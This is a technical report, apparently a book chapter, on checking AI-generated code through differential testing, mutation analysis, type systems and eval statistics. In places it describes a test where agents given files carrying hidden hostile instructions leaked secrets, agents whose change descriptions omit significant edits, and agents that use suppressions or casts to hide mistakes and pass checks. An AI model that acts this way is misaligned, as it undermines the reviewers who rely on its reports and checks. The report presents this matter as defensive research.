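*Differential testing* compares a program's outputs with those of a reference implementation. It was the most common kind (30%) among the 367 property-based tests that de Oliveira and colleagues classified. It suits rewrites especially well because the old program can supply an expected output for any input.

A recent example is the Ladybird web browser, whose founder used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, from C++ to Rust. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, reports that the port produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks, and estimates that the same work by hand would have taken several months. The translated part reads JavaScript, builds a tree that represents its structure, and turns the tree into *bytecode*, the simple instructions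 that the engine executes.

From the start, Kling required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. This is stricter than correctness, since two different sequences of instructions can do the same job. The Rust code copies even the C++ version's way of assigning temporary storage so that the outputs can be compared exactly. The trees and bytecode matched throughout, and there were no regressions in 52,898 tests from test262, JavaScript's standard conformance suite, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script encountered.

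Ladybird (2026) then turned the Rust version on by default. Users can switch back to C++ or run both versions and compare them, so the comparison can continue on scripts that no test suite contains.

Kling did not rely on differential testing alone to approve the code. He also directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts and had different models look for mistakes in the result. Matching the old output preserves any old bugs, and the 65,000 matching results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for real web pages, because the tests aren't a random sample of them. Still, the most important question about a translation is whether it changed anything, and comparing outputs tested that far more thoroughly than reading 25,000 lines could have. Few new features can be checked this way, because most have no older program to match.

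### Why line coverage is a weak measure

Teams often judge a suite by its line coverage, which doesn't show whether the tests check the results. The call `split(100, [1, 1, 1])` runs every line of the splitter, so a test that made this call and ignored the result would reach 100% coverage but couldn't detect a wrong share.

Coverage also stays the same whether a test checks one input or hundreds, provided they follow the same path through the code (*Teralizer*, 2025). In the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, suites with at least 95% line coverage on average missed most of the faults.

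*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) measured how many planted faults were detected by 31,000 random suites drawn from the tests of five large Java programs. Suites with higher coverage detected more faults, but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate, and it was no stronger for stricter kinds of coverage. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not be a target.

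Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, object to this method because developers don't pick a fixed number of tests at random, and because coverage and the number of tests rise together, so holding one constant makes the other look less important. In their simulations with 231 real faults, choosing tests to increase coverage detected more faults than choosing the same number at random. But when they cut suites down to the tests needed to preserve coverage, the suites lost much of their ability to detect faults. So it makes sense to withhold approval when coverage is low, but not to approve just because it is high.

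### Planting faults to test the tests

*Mutation analysis* measures a suite by planting small faults in the program and counting how many the suite detects. It takes four steps:

1. Run the suite on the original program and set aside any test that fails.
2. Make many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a different comparison or a deleted line.
3. Run the suite on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected that mutant.
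4. Examine the undetected mutants, and exclude any that behave exactly like the original.

The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite detects. The table shows five mutants of the splitter.

| Change to the program | Two examples | Property-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `shares[i] += 1` | Detect | Detects |
| Delete `left -= 1` | Detect | Detects |
| Change `left > 0` to `left == 1` | Miss | Detects |
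| Change `bill * w % total > 0` to `>= 0` | Miss | Detects |
| Change `left > 0` to `left != 0` | Miss | Misses |

The first two mutants each delete a line. When three people with equal weights split 100 cents, the first mutant charges them 33 cents each and the second charges them 34. The first example catches both. The third mutant hands out a leftover cent only if there is exactly one, so it fails when they split 101 cents, a case neither example covers. The fourth is the mistake that charged a cent to the person with weight zero.

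The last mutant is *equivalent*, meaning that it gives the same output as the original for every valid input. The number of leftover cents is never negative, so "more than zero" and "not zero" mean the same thing. No test can detect this mutant, so it should not count against the suite. Although both the examples and the property-based test have 100% line coverage, the examples detect two of the other four mutants, a score of 50%, while the property-based test detects all four.

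No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so people have to examine some mutants themselves or make an assumption. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated every mutant that a program's full suite missed as equivalent. By that count, 0.4% to 35% of mutants were equivalent, depending on the program, but some of these presumably reflected real gaps in the tests. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, avoids the problem by having people choose mutants that each break a stated property.

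A mutant can also survive because the specification permits its behavior. For example, a mutant that went through the payers in reverse order would charge the extra cent to a different person. It would pass both the examples and the properties, as it should.

Researchers can also use mutants to compare kinds of test. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, studied 426 programs that use the Hypothesis library and ran mutation analysis on the test suites of 40 projects. On average, each property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which tests one small part of a program. This doesn't show that a suite of property-based tests is 50 times better than a suite of unit tests, because the study compared single tests, and a property-based test tries many inputs where a unit test usually tries a few.

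Of the mutants that the property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs, so adding a new property or widening the range of inputs may help more than running an old property for longer. Tests that looked for exceptions (errors that interrupt a program), checked types or checked that items belonged to a collection were over 19 times as effective as other properties, perhaps because many mutants make a program fail in obvious ways. But Zhang and Zhai found that postconditions that checked only a result's type were often too weak to reject faulty code, so simple properties may not be enough.

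### Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

Mutation analysis assumes that a test suite that detects small planted faults (mutants) will also detect the larger mistakes programmers make. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For each real fault, the study compared the developers' suite before and after a test was added or strengthened to expose it. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, the improved suite should also detect more mutants.

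The mutation score rose in 75% of the 480 comparisons, while statement coverage rose in only 46%. In the 258 comparisons where coverage did not change, the mutation score still rose in 59%. The researchers also generated about 35,000 suites automatically, and in four of the five programs, the mutation score predicted whether a suite would detect a real fault significantly better than coverage did.

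For 27% of the real faults, the test that exposed the fault detected no extra mutants. Better ways of making mutants, such as swapping two arguments of the same type, could have dealt with about a third of these. The rest, 17% of all the faults, had no obvious counterpart among small code changes. Most were wrong algorithms that the developers had to rewrite or modify. A suite might still detect such a fault, but a high mutation score gives little reason to expect it. The kinds of mutant needed also depend on the programming language. *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (2026) proposes seven more kinds because the standard ones miss many common Python mistakes.

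A later study by Papadakis and colleagues was much less favourable, finding little correlation between mutation score and the detection of real faults among random suites of the same size. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to a statistical limit on the correlation, which arises when nearly all suites detect a fault and detection therefore varies little. For example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detected one fault in the data. A suite made of a random tenth of those tests has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.9²³) of including at least one of the 23. For that fault and suite size, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.56 even if the score had been a perfect guide.

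Their simulations support using coverage first, then mutants. Until a suite reached full coverage, adding tests to raise coverage was at least as effective as adding them to detect mutants. After that, mutants were the better guide to which tests to add.

### Tests written to catch planted faults

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses deliberately planted faults, called mutants, to guide an AI test writer. The system starts from an account of a past problem, in this case a privacy bug, and a language model plants similar faults in other parts of the code. The system keeps the mutants that the existing tests miss, and the model then tries to write a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

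The researchers applied it to 10,795 classes (units of code) in products such as WhatsApp and Instagram. The model produced 9,095 mutants that ran and passed the existing tests. The system discarded those that seemed equivalent, and the remaining 4,660 led to 571 new tests. Nearly half of these tests, 277, ran no new lines, so a team that judged tests by line coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, but of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered only 36% relevant.

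Of 381 equivalent mutants that the researchers examined by hand, 93 changed only a comment, which might describe a bug that the model had not actually introduced. After the system removed such comments and discarded identical code, the model, used a second time, identified 96% of the equivalent mutants and was right 95% of the time when it called a mutant equivalent.

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% on two sets of small Java programs, using a similar idea. A high score is evidence that a suite detects changes to the program, but not that the original program was correct. Suppose a tool runs the faulty bill splitter from the start of this report on 101 cents, gets 35, 33 and 33, and writes a test that expects those shares. That test would detect many mutants, but it would also reject a correct program. A suite that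 copies its expected answers from current behaviour can therefore have an excellent mutation score and be useless for approving new code. Such tests still help when a change shouldn't alter behaviour.

Meta calls a generated test a *hardening* test if it passes when written, because it protects existing behaviour from later changes. A follow-up paper, *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes attempts to generate *catching* tests, which pass on the old code and fail on a proposed change. In the more successful method, a model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, and lists ways its implementation could go wrong. The model then plants those faults in the old code and writes tests that detect them. A test that also fails on the proposed change reveals a difference in behaviour, which may be a bug or what the author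 intended.

The method found such a difference in 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% for a simpler method that treated the whole change as a fault. After other checks filtered out likely false alarms, the researchers asked 41 engineers whether a difference was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The system looked only at changes that seemed risky, so the results don't show how many bugs it missed. Because 33 of the 41 reports were false alarms, a failure from such a test justifies asking the author whether the difference was intended, but not rejecting the change automatically.

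### Flaky tests and mocks

A *flaky* test can both pass and fail on the same code, perhaps because it depends on the time, the network or the test order. In *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026), some generated tests expected a particular value from a program with random output, so they failed even on the unchanged program.

Teams often respond to flaky tests by running a failed test again and accepting any pass. If a real timing bug makes a test fail half the time, allowing up to three runs raises the chance of missing the bug from 50% to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). Flaky tests also distort the mutation score, because a random failure counts as a detection. Just and colleagues removed generated tests until each suite had passed five times in a row. A team can do the same before measuring its suite, and should log each repeat run so the approver can see it.

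A *mock* is a stand-in for another part of the program. To test the payment screen without charging anyone, a developer might replace the payment service with a mock that always reports success. Mocks make tests faster and more predictable, but each one contains an assumption about how the real part behaves. If the test also replaces `split` with a mock that returns 34, 33 and 33, the test will pass whatever the real `split` does.

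Mutation analysis can expose this problem, because a test that uses a mock instead of `split` will not detect any mutants of `split`. Coverage may not expose it, since other tests might run `split` without checking its result. Finding a wrong assumption about the payment service takes at least one test with the real service or a faithful test version of it, because mutants of `split` won't reveal that kind of error.

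### Deciding whether the suite is good enough

No mutation score is high enough to make approval safe. The property-based test detected all four non-equivalent mutants of the splitter, but that is a tiny sample. Even if the mutants had been random examples of the generator's mistakes, a suite that misses half of such mistakes would detect all four about 6% of the time. If a suite detected all of 300 mutants, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 1%, but only for faults that resemble the mutants.

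A team can better estimate the false-accept rate by collecting faulty changes that its own agent has submitted and checking how many the suite detects. It should leave out any fault that prompted someone to add a test, since the suite will detect that one. The result will still somewhat overestimate the suite's strength, because the collection contains only faults that somebody noticed.

For a particular change, the undetected mutants are more useful than the mutation score. A reviewer can decide whether each one in the new code is equivalent to the original, permitted by the specification, or evidence of a missing test. For example, if the `left == 1` mutant survives, the suite needs a test with a bill that leaves two cents over. Reviewing one altered line at a time is easier than reading the whole change, and a model can do the first sorting. But mutation only alters existing code, so it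 doesn't directly reveal a requirement that both the generator and the tests have left out.

A good property can also be reused for formal proof. Galois' *FVSpec* translated 11,039 property-based tests from real Python projects into Lean specifications, so that someone could try to prove a property for all inputs instead of testing it on a hundred.

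## What can types and static rules guarantee?

A property-based test checks a rule on perhaps a hundred inputs. A type checker covers every input because it examines the program's text without running it, but it can enforce only rules that types can express.

The checker works out a type for each expression and compares it with the type that the surrounding code requires. If `split` takes an amount in cents, any code that calls `split` must supply one. The checker applies such rules to every line, including lines that run only on rare inputs, so nobody has to think of the input that would expose a mistake. It also rejects some code that would run correctly. For example, a function that should return a number fails the check if one branch returns the word "five", even if that branch can never run.

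A type system is *sound* if a program that passes the check can never break the type rules when it runs. For example, an expression with the type "whole number of cents" never produces a name or half a cent. Some popular type systems are unsound, including TypeScript's, which adds types to JavaScript and gives up soundness to work freely with existing JavaScript code. Under its usual settings, TypeScript treats the first item of a list of numbers as a number even if the list is empty and the running program gets `undefined`. TypeScript still catches many mistakes, so passing its check is evidence that a program follows the type rules, but doesn't guarantee it.

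### Writing the types and leaving the rest to the generator

A reviewer can use the type checker as a verifier by writing the data types and *signatures*, the lines that state what each function takes and returns. The generator then fills in the bodies. Here is a skeleton for the bill splitter in Rust, a language with a strict compiler, the tool that checks a program and turns it into a form the computer can run:

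```rust
pub struct Cents(u64);

pub struct Weights { values: Vec<u32>, total: u64 }

impl Weights {
    pub fn new(values: Vec<u32>) -> Option<Weights> {
        let total: u64 = values.iter().map(|w| u64::from(*w)).sum();
        if total > 0 { Some(Weights { values, total }) } else { None }
    }
}

// In a separate file, for the generator to complete:
pub fn split(bill: Cents, weights: &Weights) -> Vec<Cents> {
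    todo!()
}
```

`u64` and `u32` are whole numbers that cannot be negative. The fields inside `Weights` are private to their file, so the generator's code can obtain a `Weights` only by calling `new`, which returns nothing if the weights add up to zero. (The short functions for creating a `Cents` and reading the private values are left out.)

These types prevent several faults. A caller can't pass the bill and the weights in the wrong order, or pass 12.50 dollars where the function takes cents. `split` can't receive an empty list of payers, or the weights of 0 and 0 that made the Python version divide by zero. A share can't be negative, but a mistaken subtraction could produce an enormous one, because subtraction below zero wraps around by default in Rust's optimised builds.

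But a function that splits 100 cents into 100, 0 and 0 has the right type, and so does one that returns no shares. Even the unfinished skeleton passes the type checker, since `todo!()` is a placeholder that fits any type and stops the program if execution reaches it. The checker guarantees only that if `split` returns something, it will be a list of `Cents`.

The reviewer can also add a `Shares` type whose only constructor tests the sum and closeness rules and returns an error if either fails. If the payment screen accepts only `Shares`, the type checker guarantees that no untested split can reach it. A faulty `split` would still fail in use, but the diners would see an error message instead of a wrong bill.

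Raw input needs similar treatment. A phone sends the bill as text, and one function should convert that text to `Cents` or report an error where the input enters the program. The rest of the program can then rely on the type without checking again. Reviewers should still read and test this function carefully, because a version that turns "12.50" into 12 cents also type-checks.

*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same division of labour while a program is running. A developer leaves a gap with a stated type, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code before any of it runs.

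### How many faults do ordinary types catch?

Gao, Bird and Barr's *To Type or Not to Type* (2017) studied 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects. For each bug, the researchers took the code from just before the fix and added types around the faulty lines. TypeScript 2.0 and Flow, a rival type checker, each reported an error on 60 of the bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%). Of the bugs that neither tool caught, 78% were failures to implement the specification.

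If a checker rejects 15% of wrong programs and no correct ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only about 1.2 (1/0.85). The 15% excludes mistakes that a type checker would catch while someone is still writing the code, because every bug studied had already reached a public project. On the other hand, the researchers knew where each bug was when they added the types. Strictness made a large difference, as 22 of TypeScript 2.0's 60 detections depended on its new option to require code to allow for missing values.

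A 2022 comparison also titled *To Type or Not to Type* found no such benefit for whole projects. Bug fixes averaged 21% of commits (saved sets of changes) in TypeScript projects and 13% in JavaScript ones. This doesn't show that types cause bugs, because teams that choose TypeScript may build more complicated software or label their fixes more carefully. But it does suggest that adopting a type checker won't reliably make a project less buggy.

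*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript written by open-weight models came from failed type checks. Blocking ill-typed code as the models wrote it cut compilation errors by more than half. But the number of correct programs rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%, so most of the programs that no longer failed to compile must still have been wrong.

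*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) tested stronger models in a set-up similar to the one above, where each model filled in a Rust skeleton with given types and signatures. Across seven models and two kinds of task, 65.9% of outputs failed to compile when the models got no feedback. The figure fell to 20.7% when models could see the compiler's errors and try again, and to 13.1% when they also got errors while writing. The next table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on the harder task, translating C libraries into Rust. The last column is calculated from the others.

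| Compiler feedback | Fails to compile | Compiles but fails tests | Passes tests | Compiling programs that pass tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 16.2% | 32.0% | 66% |
| After writing | 7.5% | 31.5% | 61.0% | 66% |
| During and after writing | 2.6% | 35.1% | 62.3% | 64% |

Compiler feedback helped the generator, nearly doubling the share of programs that passed the tests. It gave no extra assurance to an approver who knew only that the code compiled, because in every row about a third of the programs that compiled were wrong. Retrying produces this pattern with any verifier. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of mostly smaller models, likewise found that feedback reduced compilation errors more than crashes or wrong outputs.

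Types may help more when the generator is weak. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a switch from Claude Opus to a model running on local hardware. The share of commits that fixed earlier work rose from 48% to 87% in Python but only from 42% to 63% in TypeScript. The paper attributes the smaller rise to the compiler catching mistakes before the agent committed them. This was a single case, and the two languages may have served different parts of the software.

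### Ownership and memory safety

Rust's types also control how a program uses memory. Each value has one owner, and other code may borrow it. At any moment, either several pieces of code may read the value or one may change it. The compiler tracks how long each borrow lasts.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues describe a function that keeps a reference to a message's header, deletes the header, and then reads the reference. In C, similar code could compile and read whatever now occupies that memory. Rust's compiler rejects the function, and the fix is to copy the header before deleting it. Such faults are called *memory-safety* faults, and attackers can often use them to take over a program.

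Google has been writing more of Android's new code in Rust instead of C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety faults fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, while the rate for Android's C and C++ has historically been about 1,000 per million.

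A rate based on one fault is very uncertain, and people have had less time to find faults in the newer Rust code. But even if that code contained another 99, the rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the older figure. For evidence from ordinary development, this comparison is unusually strong support for the guarantee.

Google also rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. These differences are harder to interpret because teams choose which parts to write in Rust, though many of the same engineers work in both languages.

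Memory safety doesn't prevent ordinary crashes. *Unreliable in Practice* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) collected errors from seven models, most of them small or old, that attempted the same contest problems in four languages. Rust had the most programs that failed to compile (23,416, against 12,304 in C), as expected from a strict compiler. It also had the most that compiled but failed while running (11,038, against 9,135 in C). Models have probably seen less Rust than C, which may explain part of the difference.

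### Types that state conditions or limit access

A *refinement type* is an ordinary type with a logical condition added, such as "a whole number greater than zero". The checker tries to prove that the condition holds on every run, usually by using an automatic solver. A refinement type for `split` could require the shares to add up to the bill. The checker would then reject a body that returns 33, 33 and 33 for a bill of 100 cents, before anyone ran it.

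The closeness rule would be harder to check because it multiplies unknowns, and solvers often fail on such problems. When the solver fails, the checker rejects even correct code, and the generator has to add hints or intermediate steps. As the conditions approach a complete specification, type checking becomes a full functional proof.

Types can also track what code may access. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with an experimental feature of the Scala language. A *capability* is a value that grants access to something, such as a folder or the network, and a function's type lists the capabilities it can use. If the list for `split` is empty, an approver knows without reading the body that the function can't send the bill to anyone or charge a card.

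The researchers tested this on agents working in a project with a folder of secrets. The agents could process the secrets only with functions that had no capabilities. Two models each went through 131 trials. In most trials, the files contained hidden hostile instructions, and in the rest, the agents were asked for the secrets directly. No secrets leaked, but when the researchers removed the type protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

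131 trials without a leak would only put the leak rate below about 2.3%, by the rule of three. The argument for the type system is stronger because code that tries to pass a secret to the network doesn't compile, whatever instructions the agent has received. It assumes that the compiler and the library that grants access are correct. It doesn't cover wrong results, which Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude, or leaks through timing.

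### Rules outside the type system

Other static rules apply to the structure of a project or to the change itself. A *dependency rule* can stop the bill splitter from importing a network library, or require sign-off before anyone adds an outside package. An *architecture rule* can allow the payment screen to call the splitter but not the reverse. A tool enforces both by listing each file's imports and looking for forbidden ones. It can miss imports whose names the code builds while running, so the team may need to ban those too.

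A limit on which files may change is simpler and more reliable, because the version control system records every changed file. For a task that should only speed up `split`, the list of allowed files might contain one file, and any edit to the tests, types or build settings would fail the check.

An agent's own description of its changes is a poor substitute for checking the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 22% of the descriptions that did not match the code left out significant changes. Limits based on people's past changes may also need adjusting, since *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' changes differ from people's in how many files they touch.

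Teams can also store a snapshot of the *public interface*, the functions and types that other programs may use. If an edit removes a function or changes its signature, the interface no longer matches the snapshot, and a person has to approve the difference. This check would miss an edit that keeps every signature but charges the wrong diner.

Many teams write their rules as instructions to the agent instead. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a study of the files that hold such instructions, confirmed 58 cases of style rules that a *linter* could normally enforce. A linter looks for forbidden patterns in code, and if the check is required, it blocks a change that breaks a rule even when the agent has overlooked the instruction.

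### Ways around the checks

Most type checkers and linters let programmers override them. A *cast* tells the checker to treat a value as having a different type. The type `any` in TypeScript, or `Any` in Python, turns off most checking for a value. Rust's `unsafe` blocks permit a few operations that the compiler can't verify, such as reading from a raw memory address. A *suppression* is a comment or setting that hides an error or warning.

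These escape hatches have legitimate uses. *AgenticTyper* (2026), a system that adds types to old JavaScript projects, has its agents suppress an error when they can't fix it without changing what the program does, and mark suspected bugs for a person to review. But an agent trying to get a change approved can use a suppression to hide a real mistake, and a bad cast can put a wrong value into code far from the cast. A pass is therefore weak evidence unless the approver knows how many escape hatches the code contains.

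The same problem affects measurements of quality. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026), which compares tools that add types to Python, counts uses of a bare `Any` alongside the type checker's errors. Otherwise a tool could lower its error count by labelling everything `Any`.

A verifier can forbid new escapes by default and treat each exception like any other waiver. It should limit how much code each exception covers. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), an agent that handles warnings in Java code, suppresses warnings on a single line where possible, because suppressing a rule for a whole class could hide warnings about code added later.

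Settings can turn off a linter rule everywhere, so searching the code for suppressions isn't enough. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (2026) lists four places to configure a linter: comments in the code, the project's general settings files, the linter's own settings file and the command that starts it. All four need the same protection from the generator as the tests.

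Some projects can ban escapes. Odersky and colleagues forbid unchecked casts and similar features in code their agents write, and Rust's compiler has an option to reject all `unsafe` blocks in a package. Vander Stoep considers such a ban unworkable for an operating system, which has to communicate directly with hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, and the one potential vulnerability came from `unsafe` code. A separate safeguard in Android's memory allocator made it impossible to exploit, and Google fixed it before release.

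Reading 4% of the code is much easier than reading all of it, but the reader also has to look at the code around each `unsafe` block. A block that skips the check that a position is within a list is safe only if the ordinary code nearby keeps that position in range.

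## How can evals support approval when there is no single right output?

Suppose the bill-splitting app uses a language model to write each diner's payment request. A test can check that the request contains the right amount, but it can't compare the wording with a single right answer, because many wordings would do. Two good summaries of the same text can leave out different details, and two agents can reach the same goal by different routes. Readers may disagree about whether a piece of code is readable. When a classifier sorts complaints, each complaint does have a right label, but nobody expects the classifier to get every one right.

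In such cases a team can run an eval, which needs a sample of inputs from real use, a rule for scoring the outputs, and a threshold fixed before anyone sees the results. For the payment messages, the team might take 200 real bills, have the new version write a message for each, mark each message acceptable or not, and require 90% to be acceptable.

Code should do as much of the scoring as possible. For an agent, it should check what the agent did instead of what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The grader should check that the reservation is in the database. But fixed rules can fail good work. In one booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, and the eval scored this as a failure.

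An average can hide failures that nobody should accept, such as a message that threatens a diner. Husain and Shankar's guide *AI Evals* suggests reporting one pass rate for checks that should block a release when they fail and another for checks whose failures the team can tolerate.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose 184 of the 200 messages are acceptable, which is 92%. The rate over all bills may be different, because these 200 are only a sample. If *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

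*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 184 out of 200 is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 96%, so the result does not establish that the true rate is at least 90%. A version with a true rate of exactly 90% would score 184 or more about one time in five. At an observed rate of 92%, raising the lower end of the interval to 90% would take more than 700 cases.

The team should decide in advance how many cases to run and whether the observed rate or the lower end of the interval has to reach the threshold. Adding cases until the score is high enough gives a poor version extra chances to pass, much as retrying does.

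Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a great start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A set that small is less useful for approval. With 46 passes in 50 cases, the rate is again 92%, but the interval runs from about 84% to almost 100%. Past failures are also not a random sample of real use, so the pass rate on them doesn't estimate the rate users will see.

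The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 200 messages came from 40 tables with five diners each, a bill that confused the model might spoil all five messages. With a correlation of 0.5 between messages from the same table, the 200 cases count as only 200/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67, independent cases, and the interval widens to about 85% to 99%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate the *standard error*, the square root in the formula above, for clustered cases. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, the clustered standard error can be more than three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

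Running each case several times measures consistency, though it doesn't add independent cases. Anthropic points out that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt succeeds three times in a row 42% of the time. Someone who relies on an agent every day may care more about the 42% figure.

### Comparing two versions

Often the approver wants to know whether a change has made the output better or worse. Suppose the old version passes 180 of the 200 cases and the new one passes 188. Both versions handled the same bills, so the team can compare them case by case. If the team treated the results as two separate samples, the interval for the 4-point difference would run from about −1 to 9, so the new version might be slightly worse.

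| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 178 | 2 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 10 |

The 188 cases on which the versions agree don't show which is better. The new version won 10 of the other 12. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The interval for the difference shrinks to about 0.7 to 7.3 points because difficult bills no longer add noise to the comparison.

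The two failures that only the new version produced are still worth examining. They may be due to chance, or the change may have broken something that used to work.

### How an eval set wears out

An eval set becomes less informative each time someone uses its results to choose a version. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of the prompt, each with a true pass rate of 90%. If their scores were independent, the chance of at least one version passing 184 or more of 200 cases (92%) would be about 99%. Similar versions tend to fail on the same cases, so the real chance is lower, but the best of the 20 scores is still likely to be higher than that version's true pass rate.

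Husain and Shankar therefore recommend a *development set*, which the team can use as often as it likes, and a separate *test set* for a final check. They warn that a version can become fitted to the development cases even if none of them appears in the prompt. The test set needs the same protection as held-out tests of code, and if the final check leads to more changes, the next final check needs new cases.

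Eval sets become outdated as users and the product change. Replacing cases makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, so the team should run both the old and new versions of the product on the new set.

### People's standards change while they grade

People who set a threshold in advance assume they already know what they will count as acceptable. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade a model's output and found that they often didn't know this beforehand. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each tweet. The practitioners used a tool that turned their criteria and grades into automatic checks.

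Two of the graders at first failed any answer that included anything but proper nouns. After seeing more answers, both wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. Another grader hadn't considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike". The researchers called these changes *criteria drift*. People needed criteria to grade the answers, but had to grade some before they could work out what their criteria were.

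The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. The researchers doubted that more time would help, because people were adapting their standards to whatever the model produced. A new model could therefore start the drift again.

Husain and Shankar now recommend reading real cases before writing a detailed rubric. Someone who knows the users should read at least 30, note whatever seems wrong, and only then let a model help search for more examples. They recommend reviewing about 100 cases in all, grouping the problems, and then writing pass-or-fail criteria for the important ones. They prefer pass or fail to a five-point scale because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4. Anthropic sees more value in writing evals early, since two engineers can read the same requirement differently. It also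 says that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task.

A team can still use a fixed threshold despite criteria drift. It can revise its criteria while reading the development cases, then freeze them before scoring the test set. If the criteria change later, the team has to regrade the cases it already labeled, because otherwise a more lenient standard could be mistaken for an improvement in the product.

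### Correcting a model judge's score

Grading hundreds of messages for every change takes a long time, so teams often use a *model judge*, a language model that applies the criteria. To find out how far to trust it, people label a sample of outputs and compare the judge's verdicts with their own. Husain and Shankar suggest using a separate judge for each kind of failure, with 100 to 200 labelled examples for each. Almost half of the examples should be held back for a final check of the judge.

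Suppose this check shows that the judge passes 98% of good outputs and fails 70% of bad ones. It then passes 90% of the new version's messages. If θ is the true share of good messages, the judge's pass rate should be 0.98θ + 0.30(1 − θ). Setting this equal to 0.90 gives

θ = (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.68 ≈ 88%

Out of 1,000 messages, about 882 are good, and 865 of those pass. Of the 118 bad messages, 35 also pass, so the overall pass rate is 90%. The version seemed to meet a 90% threshold, but it probably falls short because only about 88% of its messages are good.

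This judge's raw score is too high when the true rate is below about 94% and too low when it is above that, so a perfect version would score only 98%.

The correction comes from medical statistics. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge as well as the sample. If the team had judged 1,000 messages and measured the judge on 100 good and 100 bad examples, the interval would run from about 84% to 95%. Ignoring the judge's errors would give a misleadingly narrow 88% to 92%. Most of the extra width comes from not knowing exactly how often the judge fails good messages, because most messages are good. The paper suggests labelling about ten examples of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

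The formula above is reliable only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming this when comparing models. Suppose a new version gets a raw score of 92%, which the formula corrects to 91%. If the new version's mistakes are subtler and the judge catches only half of them, the true figure is 87.5%, slightly worse than the old version's 88%. As with a test suite, the team has to measure the judge again whenever the generator changes.

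A judge that accepts almost everything gives very little information. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged each other's feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most accepted at least 96% of the good feedback but caught less than 25% of the bad. If a judge catches only 25% of bad outputs, a generator whose outputs are all bad would score 75%.

### Do judges favour their own output?

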